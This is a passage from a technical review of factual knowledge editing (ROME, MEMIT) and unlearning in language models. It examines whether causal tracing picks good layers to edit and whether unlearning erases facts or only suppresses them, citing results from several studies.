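The edit pushes every value in the same direction, $\Lambda$, by an amount that depends on how much the key overlaps with the edited one. The third key has an overlap of 0.6, so its value moves 60% as far as the edited subject's. If that key belonged to another landmark in Seattle, the edit would also shift the model's location for that landmark towards Paris.

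$C$ reduces this damage for keys that are common in ordinary text, where it would matter most. Suppose the first direction is more common, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The disturbance to the key $(1, 0)$ then shrinks from $(0.24, -0.48)$ to about $(0.08, -0.16)$, but the disturbance to the rarer key $(0, 1)$ grows.

The key contains the subject but not the relation, so the edited matrix returns the new value whenever the model processes "Space Needle", whether the question is about its city or its height. The vector $v_*$ must change one answer without changing the others, but the penalty covers only the single prompt $p'$.

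MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers. It finds keys and target values in much the same way, but calculates one update for a batch of facts. That update is a least-squares compromise between the new key-value pairs and the old ones, so it doesn't force each key to return its new value exactly.

### Why its success looked like evidence

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, editing one fact at a time. Each score below is the percentage of cases in which the model ranked the desired object above the other one. For neighbouring subjects, the desired object is the original answer.

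| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

ROME did fairly well on both paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, whereas the other methods either failed on paraphrases or changed facts about the neighbours too. In GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9 on the edited fact and 99.1 on paraphrases. Its score on neighbouring subjects was 78.9, compared with 83.0 before editing.

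The new facts also appeared in longer texts. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The edit did not change the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan, whom it wrongly placed in astronomy both before and after. Fifteen volunteers compared texts for 50 edits. They more often judged ROME's texts to be consistent with the new fact than those from limited fine-tuning, but found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

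Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at different combinations of token and layer to link these results to tracing. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and those at layer 18 generalised best to paraphrases. Tracing had found the largest MLP effect at the same token, in a window centred on layer 17. The researchers concluded that they understood where and how the model stores factual associations.

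But this compares two averages, which can be close even if tracing a fact doesn't help predict the best layer for editing it. Suppose every fact is easiest to edit at layer 18, while the traces peak anywhere from layer 5 to layer 30, with an average of 17. The averages would differ by only one layer, but tracing a particular fact wouldn't help an engineer choose where to edit it.

### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

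Hase and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine of the model's 28 layers, with a separate edit for each combination of fact and layer. They measured success with a rewrite score, which is the rise in the new object's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

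An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. The tracing effect, calculated for each fact and layer, is the fraction of the lost probability that returns when five neighbouring MLP layers are restored. If the traces show where to edit, facts with a strong effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than facts with a weak effect at that layer.

At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so facts that seemed to be stored there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit at that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

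The researchers then tried to predict the rewrite score from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both. The table shows how much of the variation in the score each prediction explained:

| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once an engineer has chosen a layer, knowing the fact's tracing effect there adds 0.1 percentage points.

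The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so the choice of layer probably captures little more than whether the edit was at that layer. If nearly all edits at the other layers succeed, tracing has little variation left to explain.

This ceiling doesn't fully explain the result. On paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, which left plenty of room for another predictor, but adding the tracing effect raised the figure to just 30.3%. The tracing effect also added little for constrained fine-tuning of a single layer, where it raised the variance explained on the original prompts from 75.6% to 75.8%.

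Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, to address the possible objection that facts are spread so widely that any layer holds part of them. Tracing added 0.2 points. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, for windows of ten layers, for tracing effects at the last subject token alone, and when the researchers set activations to zero instead of restoring them.

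Part of the problem may be that a trace is an unreliable measurement of a single fact. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring localisation and editing, the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris traced to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt, and the link between the Space Needle and Seattle traced to layer 18 or 14. These are only a few prompts, but a measure that varies this much between paraphrases could hardly predict the best layer for an edit meant to work on all of them.

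### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing restores a correct answer, whereas ROME inserts a false one, so the two may be too different to compare. Hase and colleagues designed four other editing tasks that resemble tracing in various ways. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. The last column shows the largest increase in explained variance from the tracing effect with any of these methods.

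| Task | Subject in the prompt | Goal of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Clear | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Clear | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Clear | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Clear | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
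| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing was the only task with a noticeable link, and only with fine-tuning. With ROME, tracing added 0.3 points even there.

It made little difference whether the target was true or false, or whether its probability was raised or lowered, so the researchers concluded that the noisy subject was the reason. It makes sense that this would matter, because fact forcing trains a layer to supply the right information when the subject is unreadable, which restoration does by hand. Even with fact forcing, the trace explained surprisingly little.

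The result for fact erasure matters most in practice. In this test, the tracing effect was almost useless for both erasing and inserting facts, although erasing a fact would seem to depend more on knowing where it is. The test measured only whether the correct answer became less likely, not whether the model could recover the fact later.

### Choosing layers in newer models

Later studies have compared layers in newer models, but mostly by averaging over many facts rather than tracing and editing each one separately. The most thorough comparison is *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026), which covers GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. It used a refined version of ROME to edit each fact at every layer, recorded which layer worked best for that fact, and compared the results with those from the best single layer for the whole dataset.

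On CounterFact, one fixed layer was almost as good as choosing the best layer for each fact. It scored at least 0.987 in all three models, where 1 is perfect. The largest gaps were on a dataset called WikiBio:

| Layer edited | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Best single layer for all facts | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

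The result in the first row is somewhat inflated by luck, because it is the best of dozens of layers tried. Even so, the fixed layer did much better than the layer identified by tracing. This supports Hase and colleagues' advice to pick a layer that works well on average and ignore the trace. But Datta and colleagues did not test whether a fact's own trace predicts how well editing that fact works, so this is not a full replication.

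Park and Jo applied MEMIT edits at different layers of diffusion language models, in batches of 500 facts. Edits worked over a broad range of layers and best in the early-to-middle ones. This range overlapped the site that tracing found but did not match it exactly, so they chose the layers for their later experiments by testing edits directly.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result more favourable to tracing, in a Gemma 3 model that handles images as well as text. Edits to the layers chosen by tracing succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for edits to the last three layers, and scored 75.0 rather than 70.9 on one measure of generalisation. However, the last layers are a weak baseline, and a comparison with other middle layers would better test whether tracing helped.

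Many researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026), which presents an editing method, traced six models and edited the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3, the peak effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions, so a block chosen for one version of a model may not suit another. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where freezing the MLP layers had the largest effect relative to freezing attention. It also tried eight candidate blocks on 1,000 CounterFact records, which is a more direct way to find where edits work.

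### Why an edit can work in the "wrong" layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. Each layer adds to a running sum, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. In their words, "Many layers *could* store a fact, and it happens that some *do*."

ROME's second step makes this quite likely. The search for $v_*$ accepts any vector that makes the model give the new answer when inserted at the chosen layer, so it adapts to what the other layers do. If they strongly support "Seattle", the search can find a vector that supports "Paris" more strongly. The procedure doesn't require the original fact to be in the matrix that ROME changes.

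The main problem with this explanation is that it should matter where new information enters the running sum. Perhaps it matters mostly for questions that use the fact as an intermediate step.

Hochman and colleagues offer an alternative explanation. Their search for minimal paths suggested that a model must process a subject in several steps before it can answer. They propose that an edit works when it changes one of these steps, whether or not the fact is stored there. The proposal fits the evidence that recall takes several layers, but they did not test it with edits. A test could compare whether edits work better on the layers in a fact's path than on the layers the path skips.

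This alone doesn't easily explain why ROME works in late layers. In GPT-J, edits at layer 25 of 28 scored above 96%, whereas the main paths in Llama 3.1 8B ended at about layer 5 on average. The models differ, but layer 25 seems unlikely to be a necessary step in looking up most facts.

Another experiment by Hochman and colleagues shows how a late edit could still work. They let the model finish processing the subject along the main path, then replaced the subject's hidden states in all higher layers with those of a different subject. Llama and Qwen3 8B lost the correct answer more than 99% of the time. The later tokens therefore still depend on the subject's state in the upper layers, even though that state already contained the answer much earlier. An edit there can overwrite the answer before the rest of the model uses it, which is close to the override explanation.

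Hase and colleagues also suggest that tracing and editing address different questions. This explains why neither result refutes the other, but not why ROME works in so many layers. The override explanation seems the most useful of the three for explaining that.

Another result from Park and Jo's diffusion models shows that an edit's success depends much more on the value than on the location. Edits worked well when the new object was a single token but got much worse as it grew longer, and this decline was far greater than in ordinary models edited at a similar site. The cause was that the search for $v_*$ considered only prompts in which the whole answer was blank, whereas the model fills in a long answer a few tokens at a time. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the search, they recovered much of the lost performance without moving the edit. Testing on CounterFact would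 have hidden the problem, because about 98% of its new objects are single tokens for these models.

### Tracing did find the right token

Causal tracing was more helpful for choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the last subject token, and Meng and colleagues found that edits which took their key from an earlier or later token generalised poorly, changed other subjects, or both. Hase and colleagues accept this as a success for tracing.

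The finding also holds in other kinds of model. In both diffusion models that Park and Jo edited, editing worked best at the last subject token and still fairly well at the first, but performance dropped sharply at tokens after the subject. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) studied rules and formulas instead of facts about named things, and its traces also had their strongest effects at the last subject token in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

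In ordinary models, the last subject token would be a good place for an edit even if the fact were stored somewhere else, because it has access to the whole name but not to the question that follows. A key from an earlier token, such as "Space", would also match other names that begin the same way, and a key from a later token would vary with the phrasing of the question.

The evidence here is again an average over facts. Hase and colleagues point out that nobody had shown that tracing predicts the best token for each individual fact. Testing this would be a stronger test, and for "Windows Media Player", where tracing picked out "Windows", the result might well differ from the average.

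### What the edited model still gets wrong

An edit that makes a model complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" may not have changed the model's knowledge of Canada. Niu and colleagues used two tests to examine this. One reverses the relation, so an edited model should also output that Rome is the capital of Canada. The other replaces a word with a synonym.

In two examples, edits to GPT-2 XL did not carry over to reversed statements or synonyms. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended seeing a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia".

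A larger test covered 937 edits about capitals and 568 about people's fields of work. If a model is edited to say that the philosopher Anaxagoras worked in linguistics, for example, it should also call him a linguist. The edits succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but both models scored much lower on the reversed relations and synonyms.

Of the two failures, the reversal failure counts less against ROME because the test is demanding. The edit stores its new value under "Canada" and leaves the key for "Rome" unchanged, and models seem to store the two directions of a fact separately. To pass, the model must also prefer Canada to Italy as the country whose capital is Rome, although the edit didn't include any change to Italy's capital.

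The synonym test looks more damaging because it keeps the same subject and therefore the same key, but some of the failures may come from ROME's own safeguard. Niu and colleagues asked for the occupation with prompts of the form "Anaxagoras is a", and ROME's penalty is meant to keep the model's response to exactly that form of prompt unchanged. A different prompt about the person's occupation would have been a fairer test.

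Still, other tests support the same conclusion. Niu and colleagues cite earlier work in which edits worked on about 90% of paraphrases but only about 50% of questions that required a further reasoning step. For example, if an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about where he studied should also change from Dublin to Boston.

ROME can also change things that aren't facts, such as grammar. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are", and the change did not spread to "The pilots". The edit had attached a grammatical mistake to one subject, much as other edits attach a false city to a landmark. Niu and colleagues count these results against the idea that MLP layers store knowledge. A more cautious conclusion is that ROME changes an answer across many phrasings but often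 leaves answers to related questions unchanged. If so, its success shows that the chosen layer can influence the answer, but is much weaker evidence that the layer held the original fact.

### Edits at random locations

Researchers often support a claim about location by showing that edits at the suspected place work better than edits elsewhere. Wang and Veitch found that even this comparison can mislead. They studied truthfulness instead of individual facts, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions.

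Following an earlier method, they used linear probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. To steer the model, they added a fixed vector to each head's output. The vector pointed from the head's average activation for false answers towards its average for true ones. This made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 random heads usually did very little. By the usual standard, this is strong evidence that those 16 heads have a special role in truthfulness.

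But the probes and the added vectors came from the same activations. At a head where true and false answers produce similar activations, the probe performs badly and the vector is mostly noise. Edits at the random heads might therefore have failed because the vectors were poor, not because the location was wrong.

To separate the two, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, adjusting it to favour the true answer in pairs of true and false ones. Like ROME's update, each edit was rank-one, so it added a single direction in proportion to how strongly the input matched another direction. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way made the model about as truthful and informative as training all the heads did, but editing the random heads often worked just as well.

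Editing sixteen heads together might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so the researchers also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result of training all the heads, and none of the five had scored well on the probes. A single head can therefore control a behaviour almost perfectly without being the only one that can.

The chosen heads still had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probability the model assigns to fixed answers rather than the text it generates, so they may have some connection to truthfulness that the main test did not detect. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency, and a specific fact such as the Space Needle's city might be easier to locate. The experiment also changed attention heads, whereas ROME changes MLP layers.

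The same reasoning applies to ROME, however, because it also optimises its edit for whatever layer the editor chooses. Meng and colleagues found that edits to middle layers generalise best to paraphrases, which is still useful for engineering because it shows where this kind of edit works well. That may depend on how the model processes the subject's name as much as on where it stores the fact.

Wang and Veitch suggest that the strongest evidence for a location would show that it is unique, or at least necessary. In GPT-J, ROME scored above 96% at eight of the nine layers that Hase and colleagues tested, so successful edits don't identify a unique location. Successful edits also can't show that a location is necessary, because a model can learn to give a new answer without losing the old one.

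## Does locating knowledge help to remove it?

An edit succeeds if the model ranks the new answer above the old one. Unlearning is more demanding, because it should remove the chosen knowledge and leave everything else intact. The examples to remove are called the forget set, and those to keep are called the retain set. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one that never trained on the forget set.

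If a fact is stored in a particular part of a model, changing only that part should remove the fact more thoroughly and do less damage elsewhere. To test this, researchers need a way to tell whether the fact is gone, and a wrong answer from the model isn't enough to show that it is.

### Hiding a fact or removing it

In the toy model from earlier, neuron 1 makes the model place the Space Needle in Seattle. An engineer could remove the fact by resetting that neuron's key to $(-1, -1)$, which is what it was before training. Or the engineer could leave neuron 1 alone and change neuron 2's value vector to $(9, -1)$, which outweighs neuron 1. Suppose later training on something unrelated then shrinks neuron 2's value vector to a third of its length.

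| Change | Probability of Seattle | After neuron 2 shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Reset neuron 1 | 5% | 16% |
| Strengthen neuron 2 | 0.7% | 84% |

The model with the stronger neuron 2 has only suppressed the fact, and an unrelated change brings it back, even though the model's answers make it seem to have forgotten more.

Real models show a similar pattern. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied six common unlearning methods to facts about celebrities, such as which country Donald Trump is from. Before and after unlearning, they estimated the influence of each attention and MLP unit by multiplying its activation by its gradient. Most methods increased the influence of units opposing the right answer more than they reduced the influence of units supporting it.

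In Llama 3.2 3B, all six methods cut accuracy on the forget set from 92% to 0%. The researchers then retrained each model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest, where accuracy rose to between 18% and 68%. Training on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples instead raised it to between 14% and 33%. This is weaker evidence that the models still held the facts, because random guessing apparently scores 33% on this test. The initial 0% suggests that the models had learned to avoid the right answers, since a model that had lost the facts should sometimes guess right.

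Yang and colleagues added a penalty for increasing the opposing influence, without restricting the training to any location. With this penalty, retraining on a tenth of the forget set raised accuracy to only 15%.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes true forgetting from suppressed behaviour and weakened internal representations. A model that had truly forgotten would match one retrained without the data to be forgotten. The survey concludes that no existing method reliably achieves this.

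### Testing whether the fact is still there

The simplest way to check whether a fact has been removed is to paraphrase the prompt, as with edits. Multiple-choice questions also change the form of the answer. A model that no longer completes "plays the sport of" with "basketball" may still output the letter next to "basketball" in a list. If either test recovers the fact, the model still contains it. Another prompt might recover the fact even when both tests fail to.

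Probes examine a model's hidden states instead of its answers. If a probe can still read an athlete's sport from the hidden state at the athlete's name, the model is probably still retrieving that fact.

Relearning tests train the model further to see whether the knowledge returns. In Deeb and Roger's version, an attacker trains the model on some of the removed facts and tries to recover others that can't be guessed from them. Using separate facts matters because a model can learn any fact it is trained on. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a suppressed secret returned after one to three training steps, whichever part of the model the researchers had edited. They trained on the secret itself, so its quick return is weak evidence that it had stayed in the weights. A probe could still read the secret perfectly after the edit, which is stronger evidence.

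Whether retraining restores forgotten knowledge also depends on the text used. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), one unlearned model recovered nothing after many steps of training on text about the same topic as the forget set, but it recovered the forgotten keywords after a few steps on text with similar sentence structure. A model that resists one relearning test might therefore fail another.

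A badly damaged model can also appear to resist relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after attempts to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. Retraining restored 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy in two versions unlearned with variants of RMU, a method that pushes hidden states at a chosen layer in a random direction. The researchers also had to measure general damage to distinguish models that resisted relearning from models that had collapsed.

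### Unlearning at the lookup stage

The best evidence that location helps comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024). *Mechanistic Unlearning* builds on the idea that early MLP layers look up a subject's attributes and later components extract the one relevant to the prompt. If training blocks only one extraction route, the model might use another to answer a multiple-choice question, whereas changing the lookup should keep the fact from ever entering the hidden state, whatever the question's format.

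They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes from three sports and facts from CounterFact. To find the lookup layers for the athletes, they trained probes to read the sport at each layer and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models.

CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so the researchers worked backwards from the output:

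1. They found the attention heads and MLP layers that directly changed the difference in score between the right answer and a wrong one. These extract the fact.
2. They found the MLP layers whose outputs had the largest effect on those components. These look the fact up.

Causal tracing and a faster approximation called attribution patching score components by their effect on the final answer. In Gemma-7B, both favoured later MLP layers. For one set of 16 CounterFact facts, the components chosen by causal tracing included 36% of the lookup weights, compared with 9% for attribution patching.

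The original studies used causal tracing differently, concentrating on the last subject token. That tracing led Meng and colleagues to edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J with MEMIT, almost the same range as the lookup layers here. The new results are therefore stronger evidence against ranking whole components by their effect on the output than against the early site.

Guo and colleagues then trained only the chosen components, using a single loss for forgetting or changing the chosen facts, keeping the other facts, and still predicting ordinary text. For comparison, they trained random components with the same number of weights, random MLP layers, all the MLP layers, and the whole model. The table gives accuracy after they tried to make the models forget every basketball player's sport.

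| Weights trained | Forgotten facts, original prompt | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 | 0.611 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 0.602 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 | 0.612 |
| All MLP layers | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 | 0.606 |
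| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 | 0.595 |

The difference between hiding knowledge and removing it was clearest for the components chosen by attribution patching. After these components were trained, the model never gave the right sport in the original format, but it chose the right sport in 77% of multiple-choice questions. When the lookup layers were trained instead, the figure was 11%.

The advantage over training the whole model is harder to interpret. With four sports to choose from, a model that had lost the facts and guessed evenly would score 25%. The whole-model result is closer to 25% than the lookup result is, which suggests that the model trained at the lookup layers has partly learned to avoid "basketball". The random components are a poor baseline here, because training them barely removed anything even in the original format. Guo and colleagues also tuned the training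 settings separately for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model, while the random components used the settings tuned for causal tracing.

The results were stronger when the researchers replaced facts instead of only removing them. They edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a different sport, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Models edited at the lookup layers chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited anywhere else. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers also carried over best to multiple-choice questions. However, location made little difference when the researchers changed every athlete in one sport to golf.

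### How strong is the relearning result?

To test relearning, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information when the edit had targeted components found by causal tracing, but only about 20% when it had changed the lookup layers. With only three sports, guesses would often be right, so recovering 20% doesn't show that any knowledge remained.

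However, training random components, all MLP layers or the whole model gave results that the researchers describe as competitive with training the lookup layers. The test therefore shows that causal tracing identified poor components to train, but it is much weaker evidence that an engineer must find the lookup layers to remove knowledge.

The other tasks did not settle the question. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, regardless of where the edit was made. When the edit changed the sport of all the athletes in one sport to golf, every model recovered completely, because half of the basketball players are enough to reveal the sport of the rest.

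The probing results were similar to the relearning results. After edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching, probes in early layers could still recover the original sport almost perfectly, while edits to the lookup layers reduced probe accuracy the most. This is partly because changing a late layer of a transformer can't alter the hidden states in earlier layers. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or random MLP layers was again about as effective as training the lookup layers.

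The methods' results might differ because they changed different numbers of weights. Guo and colleagues tested this by setting equal numbers of chosen weights to zero at each location. The lookup layers still did best on multiple-choice questions, so the number of weights changed doesn't explain that advantage.

### Random value vectors can beat located ones

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. A model has to learn these in extra training before it can unlearn any of them. The forget set was a tenth of the questions.

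Lee and colleagues compared three ways of finding the value vectors that matter for the forget set:

- Activations multiplies the size of each neuron's activation on the forget set by the length of its value vector.
- MemFlex looks for value vectors with a large gradient on the forget set that points in a different direction from the gradient on the retain set.
- WAGLE estimates how much changing the weights would help with forgetting, and subtracts a penalty for interfering with the retain set.

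For each method, the researchers trained only the top 10% of value vectors, using NPO, an objective that makes the original answers less likely. They did the same with a random 10%, averaging the results over three runs.

Models that forget more usually also lose more of the knowledge they should keep, so a comparison at one arbitrary point can mislead. Lee and colleagues mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5% and measured forgetting and retention at each step. Their main measure was extraction strength, the largest share of an answer that the model can complete exactly when given the beginning. If it needs the first three of ten tokens, the strength is 0.7. The trade-off score in the table is the area under the curve of retention against forgetting. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set, at the point where general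 usefulness has fallen to 95% of its original level. Higher is better for both scores, so less negative numbers are better for forget quality.

| Value vectors trained | Trade-off, LLaMA3.1-8B | Forget quality, LLaMA3.1-8B | Trade-off, OLMo2-7B | Forget quality, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | −20.37 | – | −21.10 |
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
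| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors had the best score in every column. On LLaMA, their lead over WAGLE on the trade-off score was smaller than the variation between random runs, but they were clearly better on forget quality.

However, none of the methods did well in absolute terms. Forget quality is a p-value from a test of whether two models behave differently, apparently given here as a logarithm. A score of −14 means that the unlearned model was easy to distinguish from one never trained on the forget set.

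Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison between WAGLE and random selection in LLaMA three times, first using 5% of the vectors, then using RMU instead of NPO, and then using WAGLE's original scoring of individual weights. WAGLE's trade-off score was slightly better than random selection's in two cases and slightly worse in one, and its forget quality was worse in all three.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on a dataset derived from TOFU. They compared ten methods of choosing about six million MLP weights and scored each method by the amount forgotten minus the damage to other behaviour. The table shows how far some of these methods fell short of Qian and colleagues' own under NPO and its variant SimNPO.

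| Method | Shortfall with NPO | Shortfall with SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Activations | 0.040 | 0.149 |
| MemFlex | 0.095 | 0.210 |
| WAGLE | 0.136 | 0.298 |

The three methods that did worse than random selection in the earlier study did so again. The new method introduced in this study is meant to choose weights by the effect of updating them. For each group of weights, it predicts how much a small unlearning step would help with forgetting, subtracts the predicted damage to other knowledge, and lowers the rank of any group whose update would change behaviour broadly. Even this method scored less than 0.01 better than random selection, and the scores came from different evaluation sets, so the difference may not show that it works better.

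The best weights to change also depended on the objective. The sets chosen for NPO and SimNPO had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.14, which means that two sets of 100 weights would share only about 25. If the sets simply showed where the model stores the facts, they should be nearly the same for two such similar objectives.

### Do these results conflict?

The two lines of evidence lead to different conclusions, but neither supports training only the highest-scoring parts of a model. Guo and colleagues found that training components chosen for their effect on the output was often no better than training the whole model, and sometimes much worse. Lee and colleagues found that three scores based on activations or gradients were no better than chance.

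The two studies disagree on whether a better choice of location would help, but they tested different kinds of location. Lee and colleagues selected value vectors scattered across the network, while Guo and colleagues trained whole MLP layers in one stretch of the network, including the matrices that determine when each neuron activates. This difference could matter. *AI Engram* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, changing only the attention query and key matrices and the MLP gate matrices worked as well as changing every type of matrix, and that unlearning almost failed when those three types were left out. If that holds in larger models, value vectors may be a poor place to unlearn, however carefully they are chosen.

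The models also learned the two sets of facts at different stages, picking up those about real athletes in their original training and those about TOFU's fictitious authors in a short round of fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues found that fine-tuned facts can depend heavily on late MLP layers, which would make the early lookup layers a less natural target.

The tests also measure different things, so a method could do well on one and badly on the other. Multiple-choice questions check whether a fact is available in another format, and the lookup layers did best on these. Extraction strength measures whether the model can still complete the original answer.

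Qian and colleagues tested a method based partly on Guo and colleagues' work, and it did worse than random selection on their TOFU data. But the method selected individual value vectors, so this wasn't a real test of training the lookup layers. A fairer comparison would be to train the lookup layers and random MLP layers on the same facts, tune both equally, and test both with multiple-choice questions and relearning.

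Researchers also disagree about which layers to use. In one unlearning competition, *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) used causal tracing to select layers 0 to 5 of OLMo models, while *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reported that unlearning from middle-to-late layers was particularly effective.

### Value vectors that encode a concept

For some concepts, researchers can find a single value vector that seems to matter a great deal. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu et al., 2024) introduces ConceptVectors, a benchmark built from 285 such vectors, 105 in LLaMA2-7B-chat and 180 in OLMo-7B.

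To find value vectors tied to a single concept, researchers converted the vectors into rankings of words and used GPT-4 to pick out those whose top words shared a theme. One vector in layer 20 of LLaMA promotes "Harry", "Hog", "Row", "wand" and similar fragments. The researchers checked the best candidates by hand, then added noise to each vector and kept it only if answers about its concept changed much more than answers about other concepts. This test eliminated about a fifth of the candidates in LLaMA and a quarter in OLMo.

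They then tried to remove each concept with common unlearning methods and with Needle, which is given the vector to target. Needle adds noise to that vector and trains only that vector to make text about the concept less likely. The table gives results for LLaMA. Its last two columns use BLEU, a measure of shared wording, to compare answers before and after unlearning. A score of 1 means the answers are identical.

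| Method | Overlap in the vector's top words | Match on the concept | Match on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO with a penalty for other changes | 0.980 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| MEMIT with a meaningless new object | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Gradient difference and NPO changed the answers drastically but left the vector almost unchanged. Needle erased the vector's readable content but changed the answers less, so other weights must also contribute to them. Needle also wasn't very selective in this test, since answers about other concepts changed almost as much. Damaging a random concept vector had barely changed answers about the target, which is better evidence that the chosen vectors matter.

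Needle looked better in tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The researchers varied the strength of each method on ten concepts. In LLaMA, Needle could keep the match on the target concept below about 0.05 under jailbreaks while the match on other concepts stayed at 0.7 to 0.8. When the other methods preserved other concepts equally well, their match on the target was more than 0.4 higher than Needle's.

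Hong and colleagues concluded that common unlearning methods suppress knowledge without erasing it, and activation measurements provide some support for this. After unlearning with gradient difference, the average activation for a concept's vector fell from 2.50 to 2.14, and two jailbreak prompts raised it to about 3.1. But the same prompts also raised it in the original model, to 3.3 and 3.6, so the increase doesn't show that jailbreaks specifically undo unlearning.

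An unchanged value vector doesn't prove that a fact remains, either. In the toy model, resetting neuron 1's key undoes exactly what training did but leaves the value vector that supports Seattle unchanged. The jailbreak results are therefore more persuasive than the similarity scores.

The benchmark also includes only concepts for which the researchers found a clear, influential vector. Removing that vector seems to help. But many facts may have no such vector, and a concept such as Harry Potter covers many facts, so the results provide little evidence about removing a single fact.

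### Sites that move during training

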